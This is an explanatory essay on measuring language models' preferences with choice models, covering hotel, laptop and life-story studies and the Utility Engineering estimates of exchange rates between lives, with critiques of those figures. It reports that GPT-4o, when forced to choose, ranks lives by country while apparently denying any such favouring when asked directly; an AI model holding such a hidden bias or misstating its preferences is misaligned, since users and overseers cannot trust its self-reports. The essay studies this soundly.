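### Why the ratio is meaningful and the size isn't

Doubling both weights, to 0.02 per dollar and 1.00 per hour, makes the model's choices more consistent, but an hour is still worth $50. The model still splits evenly on the first question. It picks B 65% of the time instead of 57% on the second, and 27% instead of 38% on the third.

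The full logit formula has a *scale parameter* μ, which multiplies V and gets larger as the random terms get smaller. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of a Gumbel term as π² / (6μ²), so doubling μ halves the standard deviation of the noise. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that the data determine only the products μ × β_price and μ × β_time. A weight of 0.02 per dollar could come from a strong dislike of paying or from a dislike half as strong with half the noise, and no number of choices can separate the two. Analysts therefore set μ to 1, which amounts to measuring utility in units of noise. This does not affect ratios of weights, because μ cancels.

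Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds between "A" and "B", and so halves both weights, but it doesn't mean that the model cares half as much about money. For the same reason, a model with a larger price weight than another isn't necessarily more careful with money.

A bias toward one position does distort the ratio if the analysis ignores it. Suppose being listed first adds 0.4 to a flight's log-odds, and flight A is listed first. At $350, flight B then has log-odds of −0.4. A researcher who lowers B's price until the model splits evenly will find the switch at $310, because a $40 cut at 0.01 per dollar offsets the 0.4. At that price, B costs $110 more than A and saves three hours, so an hour appears to be worth about $37, even though the model's weights on money and time haven't changed.

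The usual remedy is to add a constant to the formula. The log-odds in the table become −0.40, −0.10 and −0.90. The differences between them are the same as before, so the weights are too, and the constant absorbs the remaining −0.40. This works only if utility changes by the same amount with each hour, since otherwise the constant may also absorb the curvature. Averaging the log-odds over both orders, as recommended earlier, avoids that assumption.

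### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Reusens and colleagues used this method on hotel rooms, with attributes and levels from a 2015 study of guests at a hotel in Hong Kong. Each room had a city or harbour view, was on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and cost one of five prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200. Rooms also differed in whether they came with access to the hotel's club, alcohol in the free mini bar, a guest smartphone and a refundable booking. The researchers randomly paired the 480 possible rooms, using each once, to get 240 pairs. In the prompt, they described the model as the assistant of a user who relies on it for all decisions and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

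The study tested seven models and excluded the four smaller ones: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Anthropic's Haiku. Among these four, the attributes often explained little of the models' behavior, the models tended to pick the first option whatever it was, and their price weights sometimes implied a preference for higher prices. Excluding them makes sense because a ratio calculated from such weights is meaningless. But the remaining three models were then selected partly for having sensible weights, so we can't use the study to estimate how common sensible weights are.

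| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 0.53 | 0.32 (n.s.) | 3.09 |
| Higher floor | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.38 (n.s.) | 1.63 |
| Club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 |
| Guest smartphone | 1.33 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| Alcohol in mini bar | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.94 |
| Refundable booking | 1.68 | 1.96 | 5.14 |
| Price | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 |
| Constant for option B | −1.98 | 0.12 (n.s.) | −2.42 |
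| Fit (pseudo-R²) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The weights come from the first of two runs, and "n.s." marks those that do not differ significantly from zero at the 10% level. Each weight is the effect of one standard deviation of the attribute, because the researchers standardized the attributes before fitting. One standard deviation of price is about HK$566, and for a yes-or-no attribute it is one half. Gemini's willingness to pay for club access is therefore

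(9.94 / 13.25) × (566 / 0.5) = HK$849

Gemini's weight on the club is 2.7 times GPT-4o's, but its willingness to pay is lower (HK$849 against HK$1,349) because its price weight is 4.2 times as large. The raw constants are just as misleading. To offset the bias toward the first option, a room listed second would have to be about HK$957 cheaper with Llama but only HK$103 cheaper with Gemini, even though their constants are similar (−1.98 and −2.42).

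The fit compares the log-likelihood of the full model with that of a model containing only the constant:

pseudo-R² = 1 − LL_full / LL_constant

The fit is 0 if the attributes don't help at all to predict the answers and 1 if they predict every answer with certainty. The table gives the average of two runs, the second with the two rooms swapped. If a model answered "A" and "B" about equally often, a fit of 0.63 means that the fitted weights gave its actual answers a typical probability of 77%, and 0.92 means 95%. Reusens and colleagues calculated the fit on the same 240 answers they used to estimate the weights, so it doesn't measure how well the weights would predict choices between new rooms.

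In the next table, the first figure in each cell comes from the original order and the second from the swapped order. All values are in Hong Kong dollars, and the last column is from the 2015 study of guests.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
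| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Alcohol in mini bar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models have a far higher estimated willingness to pay than the guests did for the club and for a refundable booking, and a far lower one for the view. The order of the rooms could explain smaller differences, but not these. GPT-4o's estimated value for the view triples when the rooms swap places, which is unsurprising because the weight behind the first estimate could well be zero.

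The estimate that Llama values the club at HK$1,874 is also weak because it extrapolates beyond the price gaps Llama saw. The largest gap between any two rooms was HK$1,600, so no discount in the experiment could by itself have offset the loss of the club. The estimate assumes that each further dollar counts the same.

The high values for the club could also come from its description. The researchers wrote in the prompt that access "includes extra services such as breakfast and evening cocktails served in the panoramic restaurant", but described other attributes in only a few words each. When they cut this clause, Llama's value fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864, and averaged over both orders, the values of all three models fell by almost half. When they added beautiful sunsets and boats owned by famous people to the description of the view, Gemini's value for the view nearly doubled, and the other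 two models' values more than quadrupled.

Reusens and colleagues treat this as sensitivity to positive framing and warn that hotels could exploit it. Framing may explain some of it, but breakfast is worth money, so a club with breakfast is a different good from one described without details. Padding the description with words that add no benefit would separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, HK$1,874 is best read as Llama's value for the club as described.

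### What the random term means at temperature zero

At the hotel study's temperature of zero, the random term stands for differences between pairs that the attributes miss, as explained earlier. (Abdel Haq and colleagues, whose study of life stories comes below, point out that parallel processing and rounding leave a little noise in repeated answers even then.)

This reading is reasonable, but it changes what the size of the weights means. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, shows that all options become equally likely as the variance of the random terms grows toward infinity, and that the better option is always chosen as the variance shrinks to zero. At temperature zero, a model that followed the additive formula exactly would always pick the room with the higher systematic utility, so there would be no noise to estimate and the fitted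 weights would grow without limit. The finite weights in the table therefore reflect how far the model's choices depart from the additive formula. For example, a refundable booking may count for more in an expensive room, or some combination of sentences may favour option A.

The paper also describes the errors as normally distributed, but its formula is the logit, which requires Gumbel errors. Normal errors give a different model, the *probit*. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which fits the same kind of model to language models' choices between immigrants' profiles, states the Gumbel assumption correctly. The mistake doesn't affect the estimates, because the software maximized the logit likelihood. Even switching to the probit would mostly multiply all the weights by a common factor, so the money values would barely change.

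The assumption that the answers are independent is more serious, because one wording may push many of the 240 answers the same way. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with three paraphrases, a new random pairing of the rooms, prices in US dollars, and ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. The results at 0.7 were close to those at zero. Paraphrasing had larger effects. Gemini's values stayed fairly stable, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied so much that some became negative. This variation is a better guide to the uncertainty than the significance levels from a single run.

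### Price weights that are tiny, positive or infinite

Willingness to pay has the price weight in its denominator, and trouble starts when that weight gets close to zero. Keep the time weight at −0.50 per hour and let the price weight shrink:

| Price weight per dollar | Value of an hour |
|---|---|
| −0.01 | $50 |
| −0.001 | $500 |
| −0.0001 | $5,000 |
| 0 | undefined |
| +0.0001 | −$5,000 |

The money value of an hour is a ratio with the price weight in the denominator, so when that weight is near zero, a tiny change in it can change the value from a huge positive number to a huge negative one. Averaging such ratios over several wordings can give almost any answer. It is safer to average the weights before dividing and to report the price weight next to every money value.

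The hotel study's business-traveller persona, whose company pays for everything, moved the models in this direction. Gemini's value for the club rose to the HK$92,562 mentioned earlier, GPT-4o's to HK$12,730 and Llama's to HK$9,746. If the persona had only lowered the price weight, all of a model's values would have risen by the same factor, but GPT-4o's value for the club rose about ninefold and its value for a refundable booking by only half. Dividing the first value by the second removes the price weight. GPT-4o valued the club at 1.9 refundable bookings with no persona and at 11.9 for the business traveller. This ratio is much easier to interpret than HK$12,730. Its increase suggests the model gave more weight to comfort relative to flexibility, which suits a traveller whose employer wants the stay to be comfortable.

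Examples of the user's past choices had similar effects. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the value of the club rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. When Reusens and colleagues gave Gemini both these examples and the business persona, its price weight turned positive. Its estimated willingness to pay then became negative for every attribute with a positive weight. The researchers rightly declined to report these values, since the minus signs came from the price weight and did not reflect how Gemini valued the club or the view. They suspect that Gemini treated a high price as a sign of comfort. If so, this is an extreme form of the confusion between price and unstated quality that Gui and Toubia describe.

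The student persona caused the opposite problem. Gemini took the cheaper room every time, which statisticians call *perfect separation*. Suppose a model picks a flight that is $30 cheaper. A price weight of 0.1 gives that choice a probability of 95%, a weight of 0.2 gives it 99.8%, and larger weights raise it further. If the model also picks the cheaper flight in every other choice, the likelihood has no maximum. The estimation software then fails or stops at a large weight that depends on its settings.

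Answers like these still contain some information. If the model turned down a room that was better in all six other respects and HK$400 more expensive, the six improvements together are worth less than HK$400 to the model for that user. Random pairing should produce two rooms at the same price about one time in five, and these pairs can show how the model ranks the other attributes, but not how much money each is worth to it.

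Llama and GPT-4o came close to separation. For the student, they chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of pairs, so fewer than 12 of the 240 answers went to the more expensive one. Llama's fitted weights implied a value of minus HK$190 for access to the club. That estimate was statistically significant, but with so few informative answers, a few odd choices can produce it. Adding three examples of cheap choices gave Llama more plausible values, including HK$181 for club access, while GPT-4o still had negative values for a higher floor and for alcohol in the mini bar.

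An older experiment found no rate of exchange between money and delay in GPT-3.5's choices. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens (a made-up currency) in a month and a larger amount later. They varied the delay and the interest rate, so the larger amount ranged from 1,004 tokens a month later to 27,000 three years later. GPT-3.5's probability of waiting depended on the delay but not on the amount. The amount did affect its choice when both rewards arrived at the same time. Goli and Singh call this a *lexicographic* preference, because the earlier date wins and the amount matters only when the dates are the same. Under such a rule, no number of tokens makes up for a month's delay, so the delay can't be priced in tokens. GPT-4 did respond to the amount, but it was much less patient than people.

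### When human choices are the standard

The hotel guests' values were only a point of comparison. When researchers ask a model to choose as people would, they can judge its accuracy against human answers.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) did this with descriptions of whole lives. Each question presented two completed life stories, several paragraphs long, and asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomized some of the details. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, household income varied by up to a third around a level typical of the person's occupation, and some stories had an added sentence about hardship at work or good health. They collected 29,748 choices from 2,907 Americans, weighted to represent the adult population. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it that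 it was an adult American. In one version it answered with a single letter ("direct choice"), and in the other it reasoned first ("reasoned choice"). The researchers collected its answers before publishing the human results, so it couldn't have copied them.

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22 between their choices. The correlation between a person's choices and GPT-5.4's was 0.33 when the model chose directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model's choice was therefore a better predictor of a person's choice than another person's choice was.

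Part of the reason is that people answer inconsistently. Asked the same question four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues built a statistical model to separate this noise from real disagreement. They estimated that people answered as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 with direct choice. After accounting for noise, they estimated that GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority's true preference in 86% of pairs with direct choice and 92% with reasoning. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true figure for direct choice could plausibly be between 63% and 100%.

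A model can side with the majority without having the right rate of exchange between attributes, so the researchers also estimated weights. They used a linear regression on the choices instead of a logit, and divided each weight by the weight on the logarithm of income. If a fifth of the answers are random, every weight shrinks by a fifth, but the ratios stay the same. The following table shows the weights relative to the human ones, so 1 means that the model responded as strongly as people did. The values are the ratios calculated from these weights, also relative to the human ones.

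| | Direct: weight | Direct: value in income | Reasoned: weight | Reasoned: value in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.27 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Longer life | 1.84 | 1.45 | 2.02 | 2.27 |
| Hardship at work | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.75 |

When choosing directly, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life about 45% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 31% less. Abdel Haq and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that both values equal the human ones, and they conclude that a model exists whose choices quantitatively replicate human preferences. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because wide confidence intervals can include both equality and differences large enough to change a policy decision. With reasoning, the model valued a longer life at more than twice the human figure, a statistically significant difference. Good health and year of birth affected the human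 choices too little for a useful comparison.

The best evidence for the model comes from the 28 basic stories, each of which combines a career, relationships and hobbies, among other things. The researchers estimated what each story was worth in income, holding the randomized details constant. When the model chose directly, its values rose one for one with the human values and explained 84% of their variation. When it reasoned before choosing, the slope was 1.28 and its values explained 58% of the variation.

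Reasoning therefore made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at reproducing rates of exchange. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on the most striking features of a story, while trade-offs between income and lifespan depend more on intuition, but they didn't test this explanation. A model can predict choices accurately even if its weights differ from people's.

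Consumer products have given less encouraging results. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, ran conjoint studies of toothpaste, laptops and tablets, each with about 300 people and with GPT-3.5 Turbo playing the customer. Some estimates came close. The model's willingness to pay for laptop storage and memory was between 64% and 90% of the human figure. Others had the wrong sign:

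- People would pay more for a MacBook than for a Microsoft Surface, and the model would pay less.
- People disliked pancake-flavoured toothpaste, at about −$7 relative to mint, and the model liked it.
- People preferred larger laptop screens, and the model appeared to prefer smaller ones.

The screen result comes partly from the design. The laptops had 13-inch or 15-inch screens. In further tests, the model preferred 13 inches to both larger and smaller screens, a pattern that a single weight per inch can't represent.

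The estimates also depended on what else the prompt contained. In a pilot study with an older model, the estimated value of fluoride in toothpaste was $3.40, close to the $3.27 that an earlier survey had found for people. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and much the same questions, the estimate was between $4.42 and $4.95, and it rose to $8.20 when the toothpastes also differed in flavour, while the human figure stayed at $2.60. When the prompt described a customer earning more than $150,000, the price weight turned positive. The paper lists a willingness to pay of $99.60 per gigabyte of memory for these customers, but the ratio doesn't measure willingness to pay when the price weight is positive.

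Differences between the models probably explain part of the contrast with the life stories, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations older than GPT-5.4. In the laptop study, the estimated value of a built-in projector was $1,074 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than three times the human figure, while GPT-4o's $333 was close to it. Among the OpenAI models that Abdel Haq and colleagues tried, GPT-4.1 and o3 gave results broadly similar to GPT-5.4's, and the small "mini" models did worse. But the two studies also differ in subject and design, and nobody has yet tested GPT-5.4 on the toothpaste questions. Brand and colleagues have also become more cautious. They called the estimates "realistic and comparable" to human ones in the abstract of October 2025, but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" in the revision of April 2026.

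Training the model on human answers (*fine-tuning*) corrected some of these errors. After Brand and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on people's choices between ordinary toothpastes, it disliked pancake flavour too, at −$2.40, although the training data never mentioned that flavour. Training on laptop choices brought its value for the projector close to the human one, but made most of its estimates for tablets worse and gave tablet screen size the wrong sign. It also did not help the model reproduce differences between groups of customers, such as men and women. *Large Language Models for Market Research* finds that simply adding a model's answers to human data saves nothing, because the answers are biased, but that a statistical correction can make them a useful supplement. Both methods need human answers about similar products, so they are least useful to a company that has none and can't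 tell which of the model's estimates have the wrong sign.

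## Testing whether attributes add up and whether a weight stays constant

A value of $50 an hour applies to flights outside the experiment only if the attributes are additive and the fifth hour matters as much as the second. Either assumption can hold without the other. The utility function

U = f(price) + g(hours) + h(ticket)

is additive, but g could be a curve on which late hours are worse than early ones. It is also possible for every hour to count the same on a given ticket, and for all of them to count more when the ticket is non-refundable.

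### What additivity requires

An attribute is *preferentially independent* of the others if the model ranks its levels the same way whatever levels the others take. Price is independent if the model chooses the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights at every duration, whether or not the tickets are refundable. The definition also covers groups of attributes. Price and duration together are independent of refundability if the model ranks combinations of price and duration the same way for refundable and non-refundable flights. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that with three or more attributes, if every group is independent of the rest, some additive utility function fits the choices (given conditions such as continuity).

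With only two attributes, there is no third one to hold fixed, and a stronger condition is needed. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey supplied it in 1964 and called it *cancellation*. Suppose a model makes these two choices:

- $400 and 4 hours over $300 and 6 hours
- $300 and 2 hours over $200 and 4 hours

The model has paid $100 to go from six hours to four and another $100 to go from four to two. It should therefore choose $400 and 2 hours over $200 and 6 hours. Adding the two inequalities shows this, because f($300) and g(4 hours) appear on both sides and cancel. The argument doesn't assume that f and g are linear.

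A model that never chooses a flight at twice the lowest fare would make the first two choices and take the $200 flight in the third comparison. Its choices still fit a ranking of all six flights, so they contain no cycle and pass the consistency tests. But no additive function fits them, and any weights on price and time would misdescribe the model.

Luce and Tukey's theorem also requires that any change in one attribute can be offset by a change in the other, and that no difference is infinitely large compared with another. Choosers who refuse to trade one attribute for the other violate these conditions.

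### The same swap under two backgrounds

Log-odds give a simpler test with the matched questions in the eight-flight design. The model chooses between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350, once with both tickets refundable and once with both non-refundable. Any difference between the two log-odds is the *interaction*.

Suppose the log-odds of choosing the cheaper flight are −1.0 when the tickets are refundable and −0.2 when they aren't. If saving $150 is worth 2 units of utility in both cases, the three hours are worth 3 units ($75 an hour) with refundable tickets and 2.2 units ($55 an hour) without. An additive model fitted to all the answers would give an hourly value between the two, which is wrong for both kinds of ticket.

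The interaction doesn't show which weight changed. The same two log-odds would result if the value of time stayed at 3 units and the value of saving $150 rose from 2 to 2.8. To tell which weight changed, the researcher can ask the model to choose between flights that differ only in price, for each kind of ticket, and then between flights that differ only in time. These are dominance pairs, which a model answers the same way almost every time, so the researcher needs to compare the probabilities of the answer letters instead of sampled answers.

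With a hundred sampled answers per question, the standard error of the interaction in this example is about 0.3. An interaction of 0.8 would stand out, but one of 0.3 would not, and cutting the standard error to 0.1 would take about 900 answers per question. Both versions should use the same set of wordings, so that a constant bias toward one letter cancels in the subtraction. The size of the interaction matters more than its statistical significance. An interaction of 0.1 that came only from the value of time would change the value of an hour by $2.50, which few users would notice.

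The test for a constant weight works the same way within one attribute. The researcher compares the log-odds that the model pays $50 more to cut five hours to four with the log-odds that it pays $50 more to cut three hours to two. If the two differ, g is a curve, and the researcher should report a value for each hour. In Brand and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred 13-inch laptop screens to anything larger or smaller, so its weight on screen size was not constant.

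Both tests assume that the logit correctly relates preferences to choice probabilities. If a model's probabilities level off near 1 for reasons unrelated to its preferences, the tests would show an interaction wherever one background makes the choice easier. Cancellation doesn't depend on the logit because it uses only the more likely answer to each question, so it can confirm an interaction that the log-odds suggest.

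### Bundles of two tasks

A small 2026 experiment tested additivity using tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks that Anthropic had used to study an earlier model's preferences. Five were appealing, such as designing a deep-sea creature, and five were harmful, such as creating a lethal virus. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models did not carry out the tasks they chose. Each comparison appeared in five wordings. A logit model with one utility per task converted the answers into ratings, with "Do nothing" set to zero.

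The experiment then offered two tasks in a row against two others. If tasks are additive, the rating of a sequence should equal the sum of its tasks' ratings. The sums correlated with the sequence ratings, though far from perfectly, so single-task ratings were of some use in predicting choices between bundles. For GPT-5 mini, a straight-line fit predicted ratings that were too low for sequences of the most disliked tasks and too high for sequences of more neutral ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks, whereas under additivity two tasks that are each preferred to doing nothing should also be preferred to it together.

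The correlation is weaker support for additivity than it looks, because the list has five appealing and five harmful tasks, and any rule that avoids harm would produce a correlation. A model that judged a sequence only by its worst task would rate two harmful tasks about as badly as one, and GPT-5 mini departed from the line in that direction. A stricter test would use the swap from the previous section, comparing the poem with the deep-sea creature first when a water-filter guide follows both and then when the virus follows both.

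The answer format also changed the ratings. In one format the model had to pick an option. In the other it could write freely, and a separate model identified its choice. Every rating kept its sign across the two formats and the two models, but the sizes often differed substantially, and some confidence intervals for the two formats did not overlap. In free text, both models frequently refused to choose between two disliked tasks, which left those ratings very uncertain. The researcher tested the two-task sequences only in the format that required a choice.

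### How a choice becomes an exchange rate between lives

The best-known exchange rates for language models come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Deriving that figure took four steps, each with its own assumption.

1. The researchers describe outcomes as quantities of a good, such as N people from a given country being saved from terminal illness. The model sees two outcomes, and the prompt asks which implied state of the world it would prefer. It must answer "A" or "B". Each pair gets ten answers in each order.
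2. They fit a random utility model in which every outcome has its own average utility μ and its own variance σ². The random terms are normal instead of Gumbel, so the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This step doesn't assume any relation between saving 10 people and saving 100.
3. For each good X, they fit a curve to the averages, U_X(N) = a_X × ln N + b_X. They drop goods for which the curve fits badly.
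4. They find the quantities of two goods that have the same utility, and the ratio of those quantities is the exchange rate.

The logarithm in step 3 means that a weight per life does not exist. Going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A constant *ratio* between two goods is still possible, but only if their curves have the same slope a. Setting the two utilities equal gives

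N_X = e^((b_Y − b_X) / a_X) × N_Y^(a_Y / a_X)

and the exponent on N_Y is 1 only when the slopes match.

Suppose that U_X = ln N and U_Y = 1 + 0.5 × ln N. One Y has a utility of 1, which takes e¹ = 2.72 units of X to match. For larger quantities the rate reverses:

| Units of Y | Utility | Equivalent units of X | X per unit of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 8.60 | 0.86 |
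| 100 | 3.30 | 27.2 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 86.0 | 0.09 |

One Y is worth 2.72 X, but that rate does not hold for a hundred Y. The rate also depends on where the calculation starts. One X has a utility of zero, which matches 0.135 of a Y, so starting from one X gives a rate of 7.39 X per Y. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one figure for each pair, but a single figure describes the choices well only if the slopes are close. Reports should therefore give the range of quantities along with the rate.

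The exchange rate also depends on the slope. Suppose two countries have the same slope and their values of b differ by 0.58. If the random terms in the difference have a standard deviation of 1, the model picks the favoured country 72% of the time when the numbers are equal. With a slope of 1, this preference gives an exchange rate of 1.8 to 1. With a slope of 0.25, the rate is 10 to 1, because the number of people affects the model's choices less and more people are needed to offset the same preference. A rate of 10 to 1 may thus reflect a mild preference between countries and a weak response to the number of people. The slope has the same role here as the price weight in willingness to pay.

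### What the study found, and what changed the numbers

*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a blog post by Arctotherium that applies a similar method to newer models, gives GPT-4o's full ranking of lives by country in the original study, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life about as much as 20 American lives. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country when asked directly, and they call the hidden ranking a morally concerning bias.

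The researchers have good evidence that GPT-4o's choices have structure. For a broader set of 500 outcomes, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Translating the questions into six other languages, changing the labels or adding pages of software logs barely altered the utilities. But the researchers measured this stability with correlations between sets of utilities, which can be very high even when the rates shift a lot. Saving a child will rank above receiving a coffee mug in any language, and differences that large dominate the correlation, so a high correlation is only weak evidence that Italy and Germany stay the same distance apart.

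Critics have mostly challenged the numbers by changing the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of forcing a choice by having GPT-4o compare lives on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o consistently rated lives from different countries as equal, but the unequal ratings returned on a four-point scale without the midpoint.

This shows that GPT-4o doesn't give the ranking unless it is forced to choose. The forced answers still reflect some leaning, because a model with none would have split evenly between the countries or followed the position of the options, and its fitted utilities would have come out equal. The two results are consistent if GPT-4o treats lives as equal when it can and breaks ties in a consistent way when it can't. That tie-breaking rule could matter to someone who forces the model to choose, but it is weak evidence that the model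 would give up ten people to save one.

Other critics pointed out that the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did for many pairs. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model that answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference, and that averaging over the orders turns those answers into an even split. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but had a clear preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities predict choices better for many models.

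The reply justifies averaging over the two orders, but a model that always chooses A may not be indifferent. A constant bias toward the first letter would also produce this pattern only in close choices, and averaging probabilities would then understate any preference the model has. Suppose a model favours x over y by 1 in log-odds and option A by 3. It chooses x 98% of the time when x is listed first and 12% of the time when x is second. The average is 55%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.2. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the preference of 1.

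The most damaging result comes from a replication that clarified the question. The original prompt asks which of two states of the world is better, but "five people are saved" leaves unclear what happens to the people in the other option. The replication used the study's own code but reworded each option to include who was saved and who died.

| GPT-4o | Original question | With the deaths stated |
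|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups stayed in the same order in every row, but most of the difference between them disappeared. The value of one Nigerian life fell from about 12 American lives to 2. Either a smaller gap between countries or a stronger response to the number of people could have caused this, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

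The study's first author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, so explicitly stating the deaths changes the states being compared, and the utilities needn't match. He added that the rates come much closer to one when the models reason before answering. Both points are reasonable, but in making them he concedes the critics' main objection. A rate that compares two pieces of news doesn't measure willingness to sacrifice one group for another, and if that rate moves toward one when the model reasons first, it doesn't describe the model in general.

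Reasoning doesn't make the rates stable, either. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write up to 768 tokens before each choice. They presented the same pairs within different writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script) and with no task. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of different kinds of outcome held, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one.

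A second experiment asked the models which of two countries had better "vibes", was more democratic and so on. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared the choices made under pairs of jobs, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 tests. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned further toward the Global South in vlog scripts and further toward the Global North when given no job, so the bare question is not a neutral midpoint.

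Some of this variation may be appropriate. A model drafting a Reddit post could be predicting what a Reddit user would write, without any change in its own preferences. This makes little difference for the exchange rates, because there is no reason to treat one job's rate, rather than another's, as the real one.

Rankings of countries have held up better than the ratios. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) lists fitted utilities for saving 60 people, with Kenya, Ethiopia and DR Congo at the top. The ranking of religions looks less durable, because in the same paper saving 1,000 Christians ranks above saving 1,000 atheists, the reverse of GPT-4o's order. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4o leans toward people in poorer countries when forced to choose without reasoning, but the method isn't precise enough to support the figure of ten to one.

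### Choosers that don't trade off

Two attributes have an exchange rate only if enough of one can make up for a loss in the other. Some choosers follow rules under which no amount is enough, but software will still estimate weights for them.

Under a lexicographic rule, like the one Goli and Singh found in GPT-3.5, the chooser takes the cheaper flight however slow it is, so the choice depends on the sign of the price difference and not its size. Choices made this way satisfy cancellation and, in a small design, every other test of additivity. For the eight flights, gains of p = 4, t = 2 and r = 1 reproduce the choices of a model that compares price first, then time, then the ticket, because the gain for price is larger than the other two combined.

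When a model always takes the cheaper flight, the estimated value of an hour depends on the smallest price gap in the design, which is a sign that the model may not be trading money for time at all. If the closest fares are $30 apart and the model never pays the extra $30 to save three hours, the estimate is less than $10 an hour. With fares $3 apart, it is less than $1, and with fares 30 cents apart, less than 10 cents. A model that did trade money for time would take the faster flight once the gap was small enough. The researcher should therefore keep narrowing the gap and, if the choice never changes, report a lexicographic rule over the range tested.

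A *threshold* chooser ignores an attribute until it crosses a limit. Suppose a model doesn't care about price up to $300, and above that the log-odds of choosing a flight drop by 4. It also gives each hour a weight of 0.5. The value of an hour then depends on the two prices that the researcher happened to choose:

| Price levels | Estimated weight per dollar | Apparent value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
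| $200 and $280 | 0 | undefined |
| $200 and $350 | 0.027 | $18.75 |
| $290 and $310 | 0.2 | $2.50 |

None of these values describes the model, which accepts any fare up to $300 to save an hour and very rarely accepts a higher one. Testing five or six price levels would reveal the step. A limit on a single attribute is still additive, because f(price) can be a step function, but limits that apply jointly are not. If a flight is acceptable only when it costs less than $300 and takes less than four hours, cutting the fare from $350 to $250 makes a great difference to a two-hour flight and none to a six-hour one. Testing the same swap under two backgrounds will detect this.

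A chooser may also ignore an attribute, which economists call *attribute non-attendance*. Changing the attribute then doesn't change the log-odds, and its estimated weight is close to zero. That weight is correct if the model always ignores the attribute, but a single weight is misleading if the model ignores it only some of the time. Suppose price has a weight of −0.02 per dollar in half of the wordings and zero in the other half, while an hour has a weight of −0.5 in all of them. In the wordings where price counts, an hour is worth $25. Averaging the weights over all wordings gives −0.01 for price and values an hour at $50, which is not the rate in any wording. Estimating the weights separately for each wording shows the two groups. An absurd level can also help, because a model that doesn't react to a $20,000 fare is probably ignoring price.

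Moral rules are the hardest case for fitted weights. Mazeika and colleagues list as a limitation that utilities can represent a strict prohibition only by taking infinite values. Because the two-task experiment forced a choice, the lethal virus had to receive a finite rating. Taken literally, that rating implies that enough poems and deep-sea creatures would make up for the virus. A researcher can test this by adding pleasant tasks to the harmful option, one at a time, and allowing the model to refuse. If the model still refuses however long the list gets, the rating describes only how it answers when it can't refuse, and there is no rate at which it trades pleasant tasks against the harmful one.

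## Separating what a model believes from what it values

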